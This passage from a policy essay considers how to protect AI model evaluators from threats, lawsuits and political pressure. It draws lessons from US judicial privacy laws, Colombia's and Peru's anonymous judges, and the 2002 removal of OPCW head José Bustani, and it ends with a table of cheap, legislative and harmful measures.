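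How much of this applies to AI is unclear. Many attacks on judges come from people with a personal grievance, such as Salas's attacker or the disappointed litigant who killed the husband and mother of a Chicago judge in 2005. Evaluators may provoke fewer such grievances, since they don't send anyone to prison or decide who gets custody of a child. But judges are also targeted for political reasons. After Judge James Robart blocked President Trump's travel ban in 2017, critics posted his home address and phone number online. He received 40,000 messages, of which 1,100 were serious enough to investigate, according to the Federal Bar Association's *Capitol Hill Day 2026 Resource Materials* (2026). An evaluator whose report delayed a popular model or embarrassed a president could be targeted in the same way within a day.

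### What the Anderl Act does

Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022. It covers current and retired federal judges, their close relatives and anyone who lives with them. It protects information including home addresses, personal phone numbers and email addresses, bank details, number plates, children's schools and relatives' workplaces.

A judge, or someone acting for the judge, starts the process by sending a written request to whoever is displaying the information. A government agency then has 72 hours to take it off public view, though it may keep the record itself. Data brokers, companies that sell personal details of people they have no direct dealings with, have the same deadline and may not pass the information on afterwards. The act also forbids brokers from knowingly selling or buying such information. Other businesses and individuals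 may not post it online once they have received a request. The act makes exceptions for news and commentary on matters of public concern, for details the judge has chosen to publish since the act passed, and for information lawfully obtained from the federal government.

If the recipient ignores the request, the judge cannot sue under the act. The director of the courts' administrative office, or in some specialised courts the chief judge, can seek a court order through the Justice Department. The recipient faces financial liability only if it knowingly disobeys that order. A company may then have to pay for the actual harm and the legal costs, while an agency faces a fine of up to $4,000. A judge who has ruled against the administration therefore depends on its lawyers to enforce the act.

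There is little evidence that the act works. About 80% of sitting judges have enrolled in a programme that helps them remove their details, according to the U.S. Courts' *Facilities and Security*, but that figure does not measure how much information has been removed. Ciolli notes that no lawsuit under the act had been publicised by early 2026. Fix the Court's *What We Can Learn From Recent FOIAs to the U.S. Marshals Service* (2026) reported, after two requests for records, that the Marshals have no figures on takedown requests and do not record how many people are arrested for threatening judges.

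There are clearer signs that judges' addresses remain easy to find. In fiscal 2025 strangers sent more than 100 unordered pizzas to the homes of judges and their relatives, over 20 of them in the name of Salas's murdered son. Some local government websites still show judges' addresses, and one also displays the floor plan of a judge's home. Congress did not fund state and local efforts to remove such details until fiscal 2026, when it gave $7.5 million. A study by Incogni, covered in The Record's *Personal info on federal judges is widely accessible online*, found that people-search sites probably listed 56% of the 270 appeals judges it examined. Incogni sells data removal, so it gains from alarming results. The act may still stop an attacker who gives up after one quick search, but nobody can measure how often it does.

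New Jersey's version is stronger. It covers police officers, prosecutors and child protection investigators as well as judges, and lets them sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. People can also transfer their claims to someone else, which has led to hundreds of lawsuits, many on behalf of thousands of people.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that hiding judges' details could hinder reporting that holds them to account. New Jersey's law has already led to a case of this kind, in which a local journalist wanted to publish the home address of a city police director who lived about two hours' drive from the city. In 2025 the state's supreme court ruled against the journalist, who could still report which town the director lived in. That seems a reasonable line, because the public needed to know only how far away the director lived. Whether such laws are constitutional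 is still unsettled. A federal judge struck down part of West Virginia's law in 2025, and a federal appeals court was considering New Jersey's in August 2026, according to Clark Hill's *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement* (2026).

The Marshals who guard judges belong to the executive branch, and judges also fear that it could withdraw their protection or move the officers to immigration enforcement. *Growing judicial security risks deserve innovative solutions*, a letter from the ethics watchdog CREW, proposed giving the courts their own security office and letting them pay local police or private firms for extra help. Evaluators should be equally wary of relying for their safety on a developer or government that they may have to criticise.

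### The anonymous judges of Colombia and Peru

Colombia went further and hid its judges' identities. Drug traffickers had murdered many judges during the 1980s, so in 1991 the country moved drug and terrorism cases to special courts where judges sat behind one-way glass, disguised their voices electronically and signed rulings with a number. Peru introduced anonymous judges for terrorism and treason cases in 1992, during its war with the Shining Path guerrillas.

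Anonymity was meant to stop criminals from finding a judge to bribe or kill, and to let judges convict dangerous people without fear for their families. The protection was imperfect because court staff and others still knew who the judges were. In September 1992 gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, an anonymous judge handling a murder case against the drug lord Pablo Escobar.

Human rights bodies condemned the use of anonymous judges as unfair to defendants. The leading ruling, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Castillo Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), concerned four Chileans whom military courts had sentenced to life in prison for treason. The court reasoned that the defendants could not know who their judges were and therefore could not assess their competence. The Wilson Center's *Blind Justice Always Has a Face* explains that defendants also could not object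 to a judge with a conflict of interest. The judge might have been a relative of the victim or an officer from the unit that made the arrest. Peru stopped using anonymous judges in 1997 and Colombia stopped in 1999, but El Salvador has recently used them under a state of emergency.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company facing a bad report, though it has much less at stake than a prisoner. If METR published a favourable report by unnamed staff, readers could not find out whether any of them owned shares in the developer or had applied for a job there. Almost every safeguard against capture depends on knowing who did the work. Leaving a junior tester's name off the public version does less damage if the report names the person in charge and someone outside the organisation has checked the whole team for conflicts of interest.

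### Weapons inspectors and José Bustani

International weapons inspectors work openly under their own names, and treaties protect them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the country under inspection may not arrest or detain inspectors, search their papers or seize their samples. Inspectors may send coded messages to their headquarters. Their immunity from legal action over official work continues after the inspection ends, although the head of their organisation can waive it. A country can reject a proposed inspector, but not after it has received notice of an inspection that includes that person.

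These rules address several problems that embedded AI evaluators face. Inspectors do not write their notes on the host's computers, and the host cannot remove an inspector because the visit is going badly. Developers could agree to both terms by contract. Immunity from lawsuits would suit private evaluators less well, because a company should be able to claim compensation if an evaluator's carelessness causes its model to leak.

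The inspectors' legal protections did not prevent the removal of their chief. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections. In May 2000 its member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term, which began in May 2001. In February 2002 the United States, one of the organisation's main funders, asked him to resign, accusing him of managing its finances poorly and damaging staff morale. Bustani attributed the request to his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention, which would have opened Iraq to his inspectors while the United States was considering war.

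In March the United States put a no-confidence motion to the organisation's executive council. The motion got 17 votes to five, with 18 abstentions, far short of the two-thirds it needed. The United States then called a special meeting of all member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. According to Bustani, the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed.

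Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. It ruled for him in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*. The judges called the reasons for his dismissal "extremely vague". They held that if member states could remove an organisation's head whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". They accepted that grave misconduct might justify an early dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body, which Bustani had not had. The tribunal set aside the decision to dismiss him and awarded him his pay up to May 2005, less what he had received on leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury.

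The ruling came almost 15 months after Bustani's dismissal and about four months after the invasion of Iraq. By then his successor had been in office for about a year, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The ruling may make other organisations more careful about how they dismiss their heads, but it could not restore whatever influence Bustani might have had. The convention forbids its inspectors and director to take instructions from any government. The United States did not need to give them any, because it could organise a vote to remove him and its money mattered to the organisation.

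### Which measures would suit AI evaluators

Some of these measures would help evaluators at little cost, while others need a new law or would do more harm than good.

| Group | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Address privacy | Evaluators can pay a removal service for staff who want one |
| Cheap | A shared line for reporting threats | It needs a small staff and a common form |
| Cheap | A legal defence fund | It spreads the cost of a lawsuit or subpoena over many organisations |
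| Cheap | Device security | Separate work machines, spending alerts and security keys cost far less than guards |
| Needs legislation | A right to have addresses removed | Brokers and local governments can refuse a polite request |
| Needs legislation | Legal protection for interview notes | A contract with a developer cannot bind a court or a third party |
| Harmful | Anonymous reports | Readers cannot check for conflicts of interest |
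| Harmful | Complete immunity from lawsuits | Careless evaluators would not have to pay for the damage |
| Harmful | Secrecy about findings or funders | It would hide pressure as well as protecting people |

Data-removal services usually cost between $100 and $250 a year per person. Covering 150 evaluators would cost at most about $37,500 a year, far less than METR's thief spent in three weeks. By comparison, the American courts asked for $920.9 million for courthouse security in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats* (2026). The known danger to evaluators would not justify guards on anything near that scale.

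A shared reporting line would also help show how much danger evaluators face. An organisation that receives one strange message may ignore it, but five organisations that share their reports may find that the same person contacted them all. The line's operators could publish yearly totals of threats, thefts and attempted break-ins, along with what happened afterwards, which is more than the Marshals can supply for judges. If the totals stayed close to zero, evaluators could avoid spending money on guards and fences.

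A legal defence fund would help evaluators respond to demands like OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics, and defend themselves against lawsuits meant to silence them where early dismissal is not available. Developers should have no say in which cases the fund supports. It should also pay for legal advice before publication, because an evaluator worried about a lawsuit may cut a finding even if nobody has threatened to sue.

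Any new law would have to define who counts as an evaluator. Congress can easily list federal judges, but there is no register of people who test AI models. The FRONTIER Act's licences would create one, although it would leave out researchers who work without an invitation. The Senate has set a precedent for extending address privacy beyond the courts by passing a bill to protect its own members and staff. Federal law already makes it a specific crime to threaten federal officials, including government testers, over their work. Staff at METR or Apollo have to rely on general laws against threats, so extending the specific offence to them would be a modest change.

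A privacy law for evaluators should cover home addresses and family details but not employers, funders, shareholdings or past jobs, because journalists need that information to find conflicts of interest. METR made a similar distinction in its account of the two attacks. It did not name the researcher whose server the thief broke into or the developer whose credits the thief spent, but it explained its own mistakes in enough detail for other evaluators to avoid them.
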